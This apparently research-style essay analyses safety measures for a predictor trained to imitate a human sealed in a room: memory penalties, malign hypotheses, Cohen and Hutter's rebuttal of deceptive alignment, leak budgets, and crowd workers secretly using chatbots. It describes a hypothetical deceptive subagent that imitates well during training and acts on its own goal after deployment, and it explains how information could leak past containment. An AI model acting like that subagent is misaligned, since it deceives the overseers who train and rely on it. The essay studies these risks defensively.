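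A model may not use the dates it is given. The paper reports informal tests on an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 series. When asked whether newspaper articles were authentic, the model often rejected those dated after 2022, but it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York in July. These tests are weak evidence about a predictor built now, because they are from around the start of 2023 and later models are far more capable. A project could test its own predictor by scoring it on held-out episodes with the right dates, then scoring it again with the dates swapped. If the scores don't change, the predictor isn't using the dates.

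### AI systems from the future

An AI that nobody has built yet can influence a predictor's imitation of a person. Suppose a user asks a predictor what a researcher would write after working on a problem for ten years, and the predictor puts a 20 per cent chance on a hostile AI taking over within that time. In about a fifth of its samples, the text will be its estimate of what that AI would write, or what the researcher would write under its control. When people read those samples today, the AI affects the real world even though it does not exist. A scenario set in an imaginary present has the same weakness if the predictor assigns some probability to hostile AI there.

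An eight-hour episode with a closed door leaves much less room for AI to influence the typing. An AI that takes over at noon is part of *W*, so it doesn't affect the typing unless it gets into the room, which would be a leak. The AI influence already in the entry state remains. If the recorded date falls within the training period, that influence also acted on real people whom the project has observed, so the predictor doesn't have to extrapolate to 2036.

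A user who needs more than eight hours of thought could run the same day repeatedly. The predicted demonstrator starts each run at nine o'clock on 14 March with no memory of earlier runs, but the task input includes the notes written in those runs. A thousand runs would provide about four working years of thought, all set on that day.

The risk in each run might still add up. Suppose the predictor assigns a 0.1 per cent chance that the demonstrator arrived that morning under a hostile AI's influence. If each run samples the demonstrator's entry state independently, the chance of at least one bad run in a thousand is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. One bad run may be enough to cause harm, because its notes go to all the later ones. If the predictor instead has enough information about that morning to be sure either way, the runs are all good or all bad, and the overall risk from the user's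 point of view stays at 0.1 per cent. This is a reason to keep thorough records of what demonstrators bring in, even if nobody uses most of those records.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* warns against feeding a model's research back to it as input, because a year of research appearing overnight is much less likely than a year of research appearing in a year. A predictor given such notes may correctly infer that an AI wrote them, and might then predict that the rest of the record also came from an AI. A sealed-room project could make the notes look less odd by sometimes giving real demonstrators their own files from earlier episodes. That would probably work for a chain of a few days, but a chain of a thousand would be far from anything in the predictor's data.

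### When a predictor reproduces another AI

The same paper discusses how a predictor might come to reproduce other AIs without anyone asking for it. In its example, the GPT-3.5 model that judged the newspaper articles wrote a short article on the future of AI and attributed it at the end to "an AI writer". When asked about authorship at the start of the article instead, the model gave a human name. The example is only suggestive, since further training may have made this model more inclined to call itself an AI, and the same prompt later produced different text.

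The argument behind it doesn't depend on that model. As AI systems write more of the internet, a given page is more likely to come from one. As they improve, exceptional quality also becomes stronger evidence of AI authorship. An exceptionally strong game of chess came from exceptional human players in 1990, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. A user who asks for a brilliant solution to a hard problem may therefore get a prediction of what an AI would write, and that AI may be hostile. The predictor doesn't need to have seen such an AI in its data, or to be very clever itself. People would be unwise to take advice from a human trying their best to write what a malign superintelligence would write, and a mediocre predictor doing the same is no safer.

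*Conditioning Predictive Models* considers eight remedies, and several involve describing a world in which powerful AI is unlikely. The user might ask only about the very near future, or supply news reports that a disaster has destroyed the factories that make chips. But if the reports are improbable enough, the best explanation for them is that a powerful AI faked them. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a hostile superintelligence already existing, and assumes it could fake any report. After the predictor sees the reports, that probability rises to about 9 per cent if they had a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in the ordinary way, and to about 91 per cent if they had a 1 in 10,000 chance.

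With a sealed room, nobody has to invent an unlikely world to explain why no AI was present. Every training record comes from a room that really had no AI in it, so a working day without AI is the ordinary case. This is true only of the eight hours of the episode, not of the years before it.

 

The remedy closest to a sealed room is to remove AI-written text from the training data, in the hope that the model learns never to predict any. Besides the objection about manipulated humans, the paper points out that a single missed AI-written passage would contradict that lesson. Sealing the room keeps AI text out more reliably than a filter that has to recognise it afterwards. The paper also questions whether anyone can control which lesson a model learns. The model might learn to predict only human text, or to predict whatever appears in the file, and records free of AI text are consistent with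 both.

At 3,000 words a day, 250 sealed episodes produce 750,000 words, which is far too little to train a capable language model from scratch. A real project would probably start with a model trained on the internet, including AI-written pages, and then train it further on the episodes. Sealing the room doesn't keep AI-written text out of that earlier training. One of the paper's other remedies, using only text from before AI writing was common, would help, but the model would know less about recent events.

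The imitator's own words cause a similar difficulty, which neither a date nor a screened input prevents. A human typed every word of the answers in the training files, but in use, by the second page, the predictor is continuing text that the imitator wrote. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests that telling generated text from real text may be easier than generating text that passes for real. If the predictor detects the difference, it may start predicting itself, and then almost any continuation counts as correct.

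The paper's last remedy is to ask only for what a human would be likely to produce. This suits a sealed room, because the user can hand over an ordinary task and accept an ordinary day's work. But users may be tempted to generate a thousand answers and keep the best, which amounts to asking for something rare. Suppose that on one day in a thousand the demonstrator arrives remembering a relevant AI-written answer, that such answers are always outstanding, and that the demonstrator's own work is also outstanding on one day in a thousand. An answer picked at random then has a 0.1 per cent chance of coming from the AI, but an outstanding answer has about a 50 per cent chance.

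## Choosing a predictor that models only the room

A predictor of a sealed-in demonstrator does not need to model outside events during the episode because, given the entry state and the task input, those events don't help predict what the demonstrator types. The predictor may still model them, since some candidate programs simulate only the room and others simulate the whole planet, including the room. If both kinds predict the typing equally well, their starting weights determine which kind the predictor relies on.

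### Why a short program may simulate everything

The most direct way to leave out the rest of the world is to record the contents of the room at nine o'clock, including the demonstrator's brain, and simulate them from then on. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Even at one bit per synapse, the program would be about 10^14 bits long.

A simplicity prior effectively rules out such a program, even when the only alternative is a predictor that assigns equal probability to each of 50,000 words. A perfect predictor gains log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, on this uniform predictor with each word. A demonstrator who types 750,000 words a year supplies about 12 million bits of evidence a year, so the room program would need more than eight million years of episodes to overtake the uniform predictor.

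A program can be far shorter if it computes the room instead of storing it. Such a program contains the laws of physics, some simple starting conditions and a pointer to the keyboard. About 330 bits can single out one cubic metre and one second in the history of the observable universe, and ten pages of code for the laws would take perhaps 240,000 bits. These figures leave out chance. If the laws are partly random, most runs of the program put empty space where the keyboard should be, so it needs extra bits to pick out the right history, or a cleverer rule for finding the keyboard. Nobody knows how many bits that takes. But the program that stores the room has to record the results of the same chance events, in much more detail than the typing requires.

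The physics program predicts what the demonstrator types by simulating everything, including the newspapers and the AI companies. With only a year of data, a rough model of how the demonstrator writes would probably beat it. But that model can also contain rough guesses about the outside world, and a simplicity prior penalises those guesses only for the length they add.

Simulating the outside world does no harm in itself. If the room is sealed, the physics program will correctly predict that the noon news changes nothing inside it. The danger comes from a program that instead predicts the words in the file when the training machine reads it a week later. As long as nobody has altered a file, this program agrees on every word with one that predicts what the demonstrator types. But its predictions also depend on who might tamper with the file during that week. If it predicts that a hostile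 AI will do so, it predicts that AI's text, and the imitator writes that text today.

BoMAI has the same problem with its stored rewards, and the remedy its designers chose is a penalty on memory.

### The memory penalty

The method penalizes a program for using memory while it produces its predictions. Cohen and colleagues treat each candidate program as a Turing machine with an input tape of the agent's actions, a tape of random bits, an output tape and two work tapes. One work tape is unlimited. The other has a fixed number of cells, ℓ, each holding a 0 or a 1.

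The machine alternates between two phases. Between episodes it can use both work tapes but can't write any output. During an episode it can write output, but the head on the unlimited tape can't move, so the machine has to do its work in the ℓ cells. In the 2019 version of the prior, a program's starting weight depends on those cells as follows:

$$w \;\propto\; \beta^{\ell}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1.$$

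With β = ½, each extra cell halves the weight. The weight also depends on which program it is, but the 2019 paper leaves that factor open. Cohen and colleagues fill it in in their 2021 version. Let *S* be the number of internal states the machine has (its possible settings, each with its own instructions), and let *N_S* be the number of different machines with *S* states. Then

$$\text{Space} = \ell + \log_2 S, \qquad w \;\propto\; \frac{1}{S^2 N_S}\, \beta^{\,\text{Space}}.$$

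The logarithm accounts for information that a machine stores in its internal state instead of on the tape, which would otherwise go uncounted. Doubling the number of states lets the machine store one more bit, so it counts as one more cell. Dividing by *N_S* acts as an ordinary simplicity prior. There are far more machines with many states than with few, and machines of the same size share their weight equally, so each large machine gets very little.

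The penalty covers only the memory available during an episode, not the unlimited tape, the random bits or the running time. A program can therefore compute for a thousand years before printing one word without lowering its weight. The number of cells is the same in every episode, so a program that needs a large memory in only one episode out of a hundred still has a lower weight from the start.

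The physics program can do well under this rule. Before nine o'clock it simulates the whole world on the unlimited tape. As the door closes, it copies the room into the ℓ cells and simulates only the room until five, treating the outside world as frozen. It then returns to the unlimited tape and brings the rest of the world up to date. The program is still short because its code doesn't include a description of the room. The two phases are meant to favor programs of this kind.

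The program that predicts next week's file can't postpone simulating the outside world in this way. It has to print the day's words during the episode, so it must already have simulated the following week, including anyone who might edit the file. All of that has to fit in the ℓ cells. If it needs 1,000 more cells than the program that predicts the typing, and β is ½, the penalty divides its weight by an extra 2^1000, or about 10^301. Being 40 bits shorter would barely offset this.

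### The space-requirements assumption

Cohen and colleagues assume without proof that simulating more takes more memory. This assumption needs two definitions.

A program is *ε-accurate* if, given the history so far and the agent's actual behavior, the probability it assigns to any future event is within ε of the true probability. This includes events arbitrarily far ahead, so a program that will go badly wrong in ten years is not ε-accurate today. A program is *benign* if what it predicts as reward does not depend on outside events caused by the agent's actions in that episode. A program counts as predicting a real-world quantity if the quantity's probabilities match the program's output under every possible sequence of actions. The number the operator types is one such quantity, and the number in the computer's memory next week is another.

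The *space-requirements assumption* is that, for small enough ε, every program that is ε-accurate but not benign uses more memory than a perfectly accurate program does. The theorem that depends on it is about the program with the highest weight at the start of each episode:

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\big(\text{from some episode onward, the leading program is always benign}\big) = 1.$$

The proof combines three statements. If the true program is on the initial list, then with probability one the leading program is eventually ε-accurate. By the assumption, any accurate program that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. When β is small enough, programs that need more memory than the true one probably stop taking the lead after some point. If all three statements hold, the leading program is eventually benign.

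The theorem doesn't specify how long "eventually" is, and for a room with a person in it the wait could be millions of years. Suppose a perfectly accurate program needs 10^14 cells of memory, one for each synapse. With β = ½, that memory lowers its starting weight by 10^14 bits, the same handicap as the program that stored the brain in its code. At 12 million bits of evidence a year, it would again take more than eight million years to overtake the hopeless rival. A smaller β makes the theorem's conclusion more probable but the wait longer. Until the accurate program takes the lead, the leading programs will be approximations that use less memory, and the theorem doesn't cover those.

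Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence for their assumption in the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated control tasks, as of 3 September 2019. For each task, they picked the agent with the smallest memory among those that used a neural network and scored above the median. They used the width of the network's widest hidden layer as a proxy for memory, and the number of variables describing the task's state as a proxy for the size of the environment. They excluded tasks in which the agent sees raw pixels, which left ten tasks.

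| Task | Variables in the state | Width of the smallest good network |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCarContinuous | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 64 |
| LunarLanderContinuous | 8 | 128 |
| Walker2d | 11 | 64 |
| Ant | 11 | 110 |
| BipedalWalker | 24 | 400 |
| BipedalWalkerHardcore | 24 | 1,600 |

Larger environments tend to go with wider networks, but this is weak evidence for the assumption. People enter a leaderboard to get a high score, not to find the smallest network that works. The two BipedalWalker tasks have the same number of variables, yet their networks differ fourfold in width, so something other than the size of the state matters a good deal. The survey also compares unrelated tasks, whereas the assumption is about a room on its own and the same room with a world around it. Cohen and colleagues say they don't claim to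 settle the matter, and that the next step would be to compare an environment with a larger one that contains it. They had found no such data.

### From predicting rewards to predicting a demonstrator

With small changes, most of the method also works for a demonstrator. The task input replaces the agent's actions on the first tape, and the demonstrator's words replace the replies and rewards on the output tape. The results about Bayesian prediction apply to words as well as rewards, so the leading program still becomes accurate eventually, and a small β still excludes programs that use too much memory.

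The definition of benign has to change because it only covers outside events that the *agent* causes. A program in which the noon news alters what the demonstrator types would count as benign, since the agent didn't cause the news. For a demonstrator, the definition should require that the predictions for an episode don't depend on anything that happens outside after the door closes. Someone would then have to assume, or preferably show, that accurate programs that violate this requirement need more memory than the true program.

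BoMAI plans with the single leading program, whereas the imitator described so far averages over all its candidates. Sampling from that average amounts to choosing a program at random according to its weight and letting it write the whole answer, so a program with 1 per cent of the weight writes, on average, one answer in a hundred. Keeping an unwanted program out of first place therefore doesn't stop it from writing some of the answers.

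The memory penalty limits their total weight too. Suppose that all the programs that use more memory than the true one start with a combined weight of one millionth of the true program's. By Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability, there is at most a one in 1,000 chance that this ratio ever grows by a factor of 1,000 as evidence comes in. So with at least 99.9 per cent probability, their combined weight never reaches a thousandth of the true program's.

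The theorem is less useful to an imitator than to BoMAI, however. BoMAI chooses its actions by predicting the results of actions it has never taken, and a program can get those predictions wrong even if it is accurate about everything the agent actually does. So BoMAI needs the leading program to be benign as well as accurate. An imitator doesn't plan this way. If its predictions are within ε of the demonstrator's real behaviour, so is its text, whatever the program simulates to make those predictions.

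For an imitator, then, any benefit from the penalty must come before the limit, or on customers' documents unlike anything in the training pool, where accuracy on past episodes guarantees little. The theorem covers neither case. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI becomes safe long before the limit, but their argument relies on the agent learning that its reward ends when the door opens, and an imitator has no reward.

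### Outside actors without a simulation

A program can take account of the outside world without simulating it, just as most people who think about next week's weather use a forecast or a rough average. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* raised this objection in 2017 against the speed prior, an earlier proposal to penalise computation by lowering a program's weight according to its running time.

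The post's example is the planets built by aliens, who choose what the person in the box writes. Simulating all those planets would take an enormous amount of computation, but the program could instead "do abstract reasoning about the probability that Earth is in a zoo". It would contain the laws of physics and a general method for estimating the answers to questions too hard to compute exactly. The post describes such reasoning as both compact and efficient, so penalizing length or running time would not rule out the program.

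A commenter doubted this. To predict the next words, the abstract reasoner has to know what the aliens would write, and the commenter couldn't see how it would find out without simulating them. The commenter also couldn't see why a controlled Earth should ever get more weight than an ordinary one, but guessed that the objection might depend on there being a great many controlled Earths, each with about the same weight as the real one.

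How well the penalty on memory works depends on which outside actors a program reasons about. During a sealed episode, abstract reasoning about ordinary ones doesn't improve predictions. A program could keep a running estimate of the chance that a bank has failed by three o'clock, but the demonstrator doesn't know whether it has, so the estimate doesn't help predict what the demonstrator will do. If the estimate takes up 20 cells and β is ½, the program starts with about a millionth of the weight of one that leaves it out. The penalty therefore works well in this case, even though the estimate uses little memory.

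The program that predicts the file is harder to dismiss if it reasons abstractly. It might allow a 1 per cent chance that someone will replace today's answer, and guess at the replacement without simulating the week. The commenter is right that it must produce an actual text, not just predict that somebody will write one. But it can reuse its memory to do so. On 99 days in 100 it simulates the room, and on the other day it can skip that simulation and use the same cells to work out what an intruder would write. The number of cells it needs is therefore the larger of the two amounts, not their sum. If the intruder takes no more memory to model than the room does, the memory penalty hardly affects the program.

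A program that did this at random on one day in 100 would soon lose weight, because the real files would keep being unaltered. A program that waited for a particular important day would lose no weight until that day came. Its only disadvantage until then is its length, since it needs everything in the honest program plus a method for working out what the intruder would write. If that method takes 500 more bits, an ordinary simplicity prior already makes the program's weight negligible.

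A malign hypothesis of the kind Christiano described also avoids this. The beings inside it work out both the honest predictions and the plot for themselves, so the plot adds nothing to the program's length. Under BoMAI's rules, they can even plan between episodes, when memory use isn't penalized, and keep only the conclusion for the next episode. The memory penalty can't settle whether such hypotheses have much weight, so that has to be argued separately.

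### How likely malign hypotheses are

Christiano's argument depends on how many bits it takes to point to the right place. By the estimate above, an honest program needs about 330 bits to point to the keyboard, whereas the beings only have to choose among places where somebody is about to act on a prediction. If there were a billion such places, picking one at random would take 30 bits. A civilisation that did this would usually pick the wrong place, but the predictor compares programs with a record of past data and keeps any that happen to match.

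Cohen and Hutter reply that the same saving is available without the civilisation. Whatever list of important, exploitable places the beings choose from, there is also a program that chooses from that list directly. Write *D* for the number of bits needed to define the list, *U* for the rules of the beings' universe, *b* for everything that has to happen for its inhabitants to attempt this and to control the right output, and *s* for the bits that pick this particular keyboard from the list. The two lengths are

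$$\text{direct: } D + s, \qquad\qquad \text{with beings: } U + b + s.$$

Both programs have to specify the keyboard, so *s* cancels. Cohen and Hutter think it was a mistake to suggest that the beings could avoid specifying it. They say Christiano seemed to accept this point in an exchange of comments, though they have found it hard to get a clear answer from him since. The direct program is also harmless, because it contains nobody who would want to deviate. If the direct program is 30 bits shorter than the malign program containing the beings, the malign program has about a billionth of the direct program's weight.

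The question is then whether *D* is smaller than *U* + *b*, and Cohen and Hutter argue that it is. They say intelligence alone wouldn't lead the beings to behave this way, because the scheme is impractical and its payoff extremely abstract. The beings would have to accept never finding out whether it had worked. They would also have to guess which part of their own universe the predictor reads as output, and a wrong guess would waste the effort. Each of these steps is unlikely, so each adds bits to *b*.

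The opposing argument is that "an important place where people rely on a predictor" is a simple idea only to someone who already understands people, decisions and computers. Written out as code it might be very long, so *D* could be large. A universe with short rules can produce creatures who learn those concepts on their own, and *U* stays short however clever they become. They also needn't rely on one guess about the output, because a civilisation with billions of years to spare could write its message in many places at once, some far more conspicuous than an office keyboard.

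Suppose *D* is 500 bits, *U* is 200 and *b* is 250. The malign program is then 50 bits shorter than the direct one and has about 10^15 times its weight. If *b* is 350 instead, the malign program is 50 bits longer, and the direct one has about 10^15 times its weight. Nobody has a way to estimate these quantities to within 50 bits, or even 500, so we don't know which program would have more weight.

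Cohen and Hutter also argue that if the program with beings were simpler, people ought to believe that some intelligence is feeding them their own observations. They evidently expect readers to find this absurd, but a commenter under *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* wrote that anyone who thought it likely that aliens had made copies of them should seriously consider that they might be one of the copies. The commenter suggested acting as the original anyway, because the original has far more influence on what happens.

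Cohen and Hutter probably have the stronger argument about the pointer, and anyone who relies on Christiano's case now has to explain why the list of important places is so hard to define directly. That question is narrower than the one the debate began with, but it isn't settled. Cohen and Hutter report that Christiano himself thinks his argument is only possibly correct for the AI systems people will actually build. A project doesn't need to be sure who is right if its imitator can ask the demonstrator whenever the imitator's candidate programs disagree.

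### Neural networks

A neural network is a single program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than a list of weighted programs. Training by gradient descent changes the parameters a little at a time so that the network gives more probability to the word the demonstrator typed. Nobody can set β for such a system, but a developer can make the network narrower, which limits its working memory somewhat as ℓ does. However, whatever the network has learned about the outside world is in its parameters, all of which it uses in every prediction. It has nothing like BoMAI's two phases, in which a program deals with the world at night and only with the room by day.

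The 2017 post includes Christiano's remark that networks *without weight sharing* are probably benign. Each step of computation in such a network has its own parameters, which training has to set correctly. Reasoning about aliens would take many extra steps, so it would be very hard to learn. According to the same post, a large enough convolutional network, which reuses the same parameters at every position in its input, has the universal prior's problem because it could simulate a whole small universe. Christiano's remark doesn't cover language models, which fall somewhere in between. Their layers usually have separate parameters, but they apply the same layers at every word and can continue a line of reasoning through text they have written.

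In their 2025 paper, Cohen and Hutter argue more directly about networks, answering a worry that Evan Hubinger and others raised in 2019 and called *deceptive alignment*. Applied to imitation, the worry is that training might produce a network with a part that pursues its own goal, which Cohen and Hutter call a subagent. The subagent would realise that it was in training, let the network imitate well so that training left it alone, and act on its goal once people were using the system. This resembles a malign hypothesis, except that the schemer is inside the network instead of in another universe. Cohen and Hutter point out that Hubinger and his co-authors claimed only that this could happen, and drew their examples from reinforcement learning.

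They give two reasons why it shouldn't happen to an imitator. First, the subagent would need beliefs that imitation doesn't require. To help predict the next word, it needs to know how its choices affect the current computation, and as far as it can tell, the world might end when that computation does. Believing that it is running on a computer on Earth, and that its outputs will one day affect people, adds complexity without improving its predictions.

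This is more convincing for a network trained only on sealed-room records than for a realistic one. A language model trained on the internet has read thousands of explanations of how people train and use language models, so it could have picked up the belief there. Cohen and Hutter, responding to a related argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, answer that knowing about the world is different from having a model of how one's own choices change it. An imitator needs to know a lot about the world to predict people. But it has never observed its own computation affecting the world before that computation finished, so a model of how its choices change the world would add complexity without explaining any data. On this view, a network can know about newspapers and AI companies and still be safe, provided it doesn't model how its own choices affect them. That requirement is easier to meet than modelling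 only the room.

Cohen and Hutter's second reason is that training should remove the deceptive subagent. A deceptive network must contain a part that really does predict the demonstrator, or it wouldn't imitate well. During training, the subagent's only job is to approve that part's output every time, which a constant could do. Training should therefore replace the subagent with something constant, or put its parameters to better use. The subagent can't prevent this, since its only real choice is whether to approve, and approving is very unlikely to make the gradient zero for every one of its parameters.

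A sceptic could object that the pushes may get very small even if the subagent does nothing clever. Once the network predicts about as well as it can, the corrections from different words largely cancel out. A switch that is firmly in the "approve" position may also respond so little to small changes in its parameters that training hardly moves it. A useless part could then survive for a long time. People could measure how long by building a part that always approves into small networks and watching what training does to it. This experiment would test Cohen and Hutter's case, which rests on reasoning about gradients.

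A project can also test whether its own network predicts the demonstrator as if the room were sealed. It can take an episode the network hasn't seen, add a line to the input saying that the national team won a cup final at noon, and then run it again with a line saying that the team lost. The demonstrator couldn't have known the result, so the probabilities for the afternoon's words should be the same in both runs. The event has to be close to a coin toss. News of a bank failure would be a poor choice, because it is evidence about what was already worrying the demonstrator at nine. If the network predicts a more cheerful afternoon after a win, it hasn't learned that outside news couldn't reach the demonstrator. The project can then train it further on real episodes with real noon results attached, until its predictions no longer depend on those results.

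## Finding and limiting leaks during an episode

How much sealing helps the predictor depends on the room staying closed while the demonstrator works. A *leak* is information that crosses the room's boundary during an episode against the rules. The task input isn't a leak, because the rules allow it, and neither is anything the demonstrator already knew when the door closed. The sound of a television through the wall is a leak if the demonstrator can hear it, even if nobody thought about it.

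For an imitator, leaks into the room are the ones that matter, but a leak out can make them much worse. Someone outside who can see the screen can wait to send a hint until the demonstrator is torn between two options.

### Where leaks come from

The most obvious source of leaks is a device that the demonstrator brings in. Phones and watches can stay in a locker outside the door, but some demonstrators need to keep their hearing aids or glucose monitors, and some of these contain radios. A technician may be able to switch off the radio and leave the rest of the device working. If not, the project has to accept a small known risk or recruit somebody else.

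The room's own equipment is easier to overlook. Printers, thermostats and door locks often connect to the building's network even when the demonstrator's computer doesn't. The most likely leak is an ordinary one, such as a thermostat that displays the weather forecast.

Sirens, cheering and a neighbour's television get through ordinary walls, and changes in light, temperature or vibration can also tell the person inside what is going on outside. In the appendix on their concrete room, Cohen and colleagues address signals going the other way, from the operator to the outside. They aim to stop the operator from sending out more than *X* bits per episode, leave *X* unspecified, and expect vibration through the room's solid supports to be the hardest signal to block. Part of their argument is that a person with only a body and clothes can't produce much energy. People outside can use machinery,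 so the same wall may block incoming signals less well than outgoing ones.

Staff can leak information during longer episodes, when somebody has to bring food or fix the computer. A technician who has read the morning's news may mention it or look upset. Staff who don't know the task can't help the demonstrator with it. Except in an emergency, they can pass things through a hatch and answer requests from a short list of fixed sentences.

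The demonstrator can learn something from the timing of an interruption even when its content reveals nothing. If lunch usually comes at noon and one day comes two hours late, they may guess that something has happened. A fixed timetable prevents this, as long as staff keep to it even when something has gone wrong.

### The leak budget

No wall blocks everything, so it helps to know how much harm a given amount of leakage can do. As before, let *S* be the entry state, *X* the task input, *A* the demonstrator's actions and *W* the outside events during the episode. Let *L* be everything that leaks in, including when it arrives. If at most *C* bits per second can enter for *T* seconds, then

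$$I(A;W \mid S,X) \;\le\; I(L;W \mid S,X) \;\le\; H(L \mid S,X) \;\le\; C\,T.$$

The quantity on the left is the average number of bits that the demonstrator's actions reveal about outside events to someone who already knows *S* and *X*. The first inequality holds because outside events can affect those actions only through *L*, and nothing the demonstrator does with *L* can add information about *W*. The second holds because *L* can't carry more information about the world than the total it contains, which *H* measures. The last step holds because at most 2^*CT* different messages can arrive, and *CT* bits are enough to distinguish them.

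The first step assumes that nobody outside can see what the demonstrator types. If somebody can, the derivation has to be done one second at a time, but each second still adds at most *C* bits, so the total is still at most *CT*.

Over eight hours, a leak of one bit per second allows at most 28,800 bits, and a leak of one bit per minute allows 480. Picking a word from a list of 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so these leaks could carry about 1,850 words and 31 words respectively. A sender who compressed the message could fit in more.

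A single knock on the door can carry more than one bit. If it could come at any second of the day, and the demonstrator has a counter that shows seconds, its timing alone can carry log₂ 28,800, or nearly 15 bits. To calculate *C* honestly, the project has to count every difference the demonstrator could notice. Here is what that might look like for one day, with illustrative rules:

| Way in | What the rules allow | Most bits in eight hours |
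|---|---|---|
| Choice of lunch | Staff pick one of four meals | 2 |
| Time of lunch | Any minute from 12:00 to 12:59 | 5.9 |
| Help button | Five calls, each answered from a list of eight sentences | 15 |
| Noise through the wall | An assumed limit of one bit a minute | 480 |

The total is about 503 bits. Fixing the menu and the time in advance removes nearly eight of them, while better soundproofing could remove hundreds. But the last row is only as accurate as the assumption behind it, and the table doesn't count leaks through a phone that nobody found.

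A small budget limits how much a candidate program can gain by modelling the outside world. A program that has complete information about outside events gains at most *CT* bits per episode, on average, over one that models only the room and treats the leak as chance. With a budget of one bit per episode, that is at most 250 bits in a year of 250 episodes. Under the memory penalty with β = ½, a program that needs 1,000 extra cells to follow outside events starts 1,000 bits behind, so it would usually still be far behind at the end of the year. At 480 bits per episode, it could gain up to 120,000 bits and might well overtake the room-only program. A project can therefore tolerate a small leak and keep this benefit of sealing.

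The budget doesn't limit how much a leak matters, however. Suppose the demonstrator is advising the small town on its reservoir on the day the town votes on a loan for repairs. By three o'clock they have drafted two reports, one for each result. At four they hear cheering in the street, decide that the loan has passed, and submit the report that recommends repairs. The leak was about one bit, but because the demonstrator had already written both reports, it was enough to determine which 3,000-word report went into the record.

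An imitator trained on that record may learn to finish such a task as though it had heard the result. A customer who asked for advice before the vote would then get a confident report based on an invented outcome. Someone outside who wants to influence the demonstrator may also need only one bit, if they know which options the demonstrator is considering. The help button's 15 bits may therefore matter more than the 480 from the wall, because staff choose their replies in response to what the demonstrator has just asked, while most of the noise through the wall has nothing to do with the task.

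### AI use by people paid for human answers

The best-measured leak of this kind happens outside sealed rooms, when researchers pay people online for their own answers and some of the answers come from a chatbot.

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) reports an early measurement of AI use by online workers, made around 1 June 2023. The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts, and collected 46 summaries from 44 workers. They trained a classifier on summaries that people had written before ChatGPT existed and on summaries by ChatGPT. Using this classifier, they estimated that workers had used AI for 33 to 46 per cent of the new summaries, depending on the classifier's confidence threshold.

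The classifier was right on 97 to 99 per cent of test texts of known origin, so the small sample was probably a bigger source of error. The 95 per cent interval for the higher estimate runs from 31 to 61 per cent. The instructions didn't forbid AI, so workers who used it weren't necessarily breaking a rule.

Asking workers not to use AI reduced its use only slightly. In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues gave a similar task to 720 workers on Prolific, a platform built for researchers (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). They estimated that 27.6 per cent of workers used AI when there were no restrictions, and 24.0 per cent when directly asked not to. The estimate fell to 15.9 per cent when the researchers also showed the abstract as an image, so that nobody could copy its text. Of the 31 workers whose AI use was revealed by other signs,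 such as finishing implausibly fast, only 11 admitted it.

By 2025 the rate of suspected AI use depended heavily on where researchers recruited. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people about drones in July and August that year. They flagged anyone who copied survey text out and pasted other text in, who pasted in as many answers as there were open questions, or who admitted using AI. In the basic version of the survey, they flagged 8 per cent of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7 per cent of 49 on MTurk. When they asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they flagged nobody, but with samples this small the drop from four people to none could easily be chance.

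Xu and Malkin could not check who had used AI. Two people who read the answers thought that 11 of the flagged participants had written their own, and suspected six unflagged participants of using AI. The MTurk figure may also not apply to people in general, because 41 per cent of participants there had closely related internet addresses, and some of them may have been working together.

The largest measurement is much lower. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, compared the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with the times of 712,930 submissions those workers made between December 2022 and February 2026. All 408 used ChatGPT at least once a week. An AI classifier checked every exchange that took place during a submission and flagged 7,100 submissions (1.00 per cent) in which ChatGPT had supplied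 part of an answer.

The classifier agreed with a human reader on 88 of 100 sampled submissions with overlapping chats. Its errors can't change the overall result much, because workers messaged ChatGPT at all during only 1.76 per cent of their submissions. A bigger gap is that the study has no conversations from other chatbots, which 76.5 per cent of the workers also used more than once a month.

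The 1 per cent is consistent with the figures from 2023, because it is an average over more than 127,000 studies of all kinds, whereas the 2023 task was summarising abstracts, which is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot. It also isn't a rate of rule-breaking, because the chats seldom show whether a study allowed AI. But Sehgal and colleagues confirmed 61 cases in which the instructions forbade it. The researchers running those studies had decided whether to pay in 60 of those cases, and paid in all 60.

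A project with one demonstrator shouldn't assume a rate of 1 per cent. In the study, 21 of the 408 workers accounted for 64.1 per cent of the AI-assisted submissions, so the rate depends mostly on whom the project hires. AI use was also more common in longer tasks, and the study excluded tasks over two hours. Someone alone for eight hours with a hard question has more reason to use a phone than someone filling in a ten-minute survey.

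Controls on the computer can't stop a demonstrator from using AI on another device. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI (2026)*, a study of story writing, put participants in full-screen mode, blocked pasting and looked for people who typed with hardly any pauses or corrections. It acknowledges that someone could still copy out AI text from another device with convincing hesitation. The check flagged one person, who may have been cheating or may just have been a confident writer. The researchers paid them but left out their results. If a sealed-room project routinely excluded such data, it would lose the demonstrator's most fluent days, and the imitator would learn to hesitate more than the demonstrator does.

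Xu and Malkin suggest that survey platforms offer locked-down browsers like those some universities use for exams. Such a browser controls only the computer it runs on. With a sealed room and a locker outside, the demonstrator's phone is also out of reach, which is the room's main practical advantage over software.

### Testing the room

One way to look for leaks is to plant information outside the room and check whether it turns up inside. After the door closes, a computer picks one of 1,000 invented surnames, and staff play a fake news story about a person with that name on a television in the corridor. Somebody later searches the record for the name. A match is strong evidence of a leak, because the name was picked after the demonstrator was sealed in. A mention of real news is weaker evidence, because the demonstrator might have read it beforehand. The project should keep records from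 test days out of training, since the test itself may have let outside information into the room.

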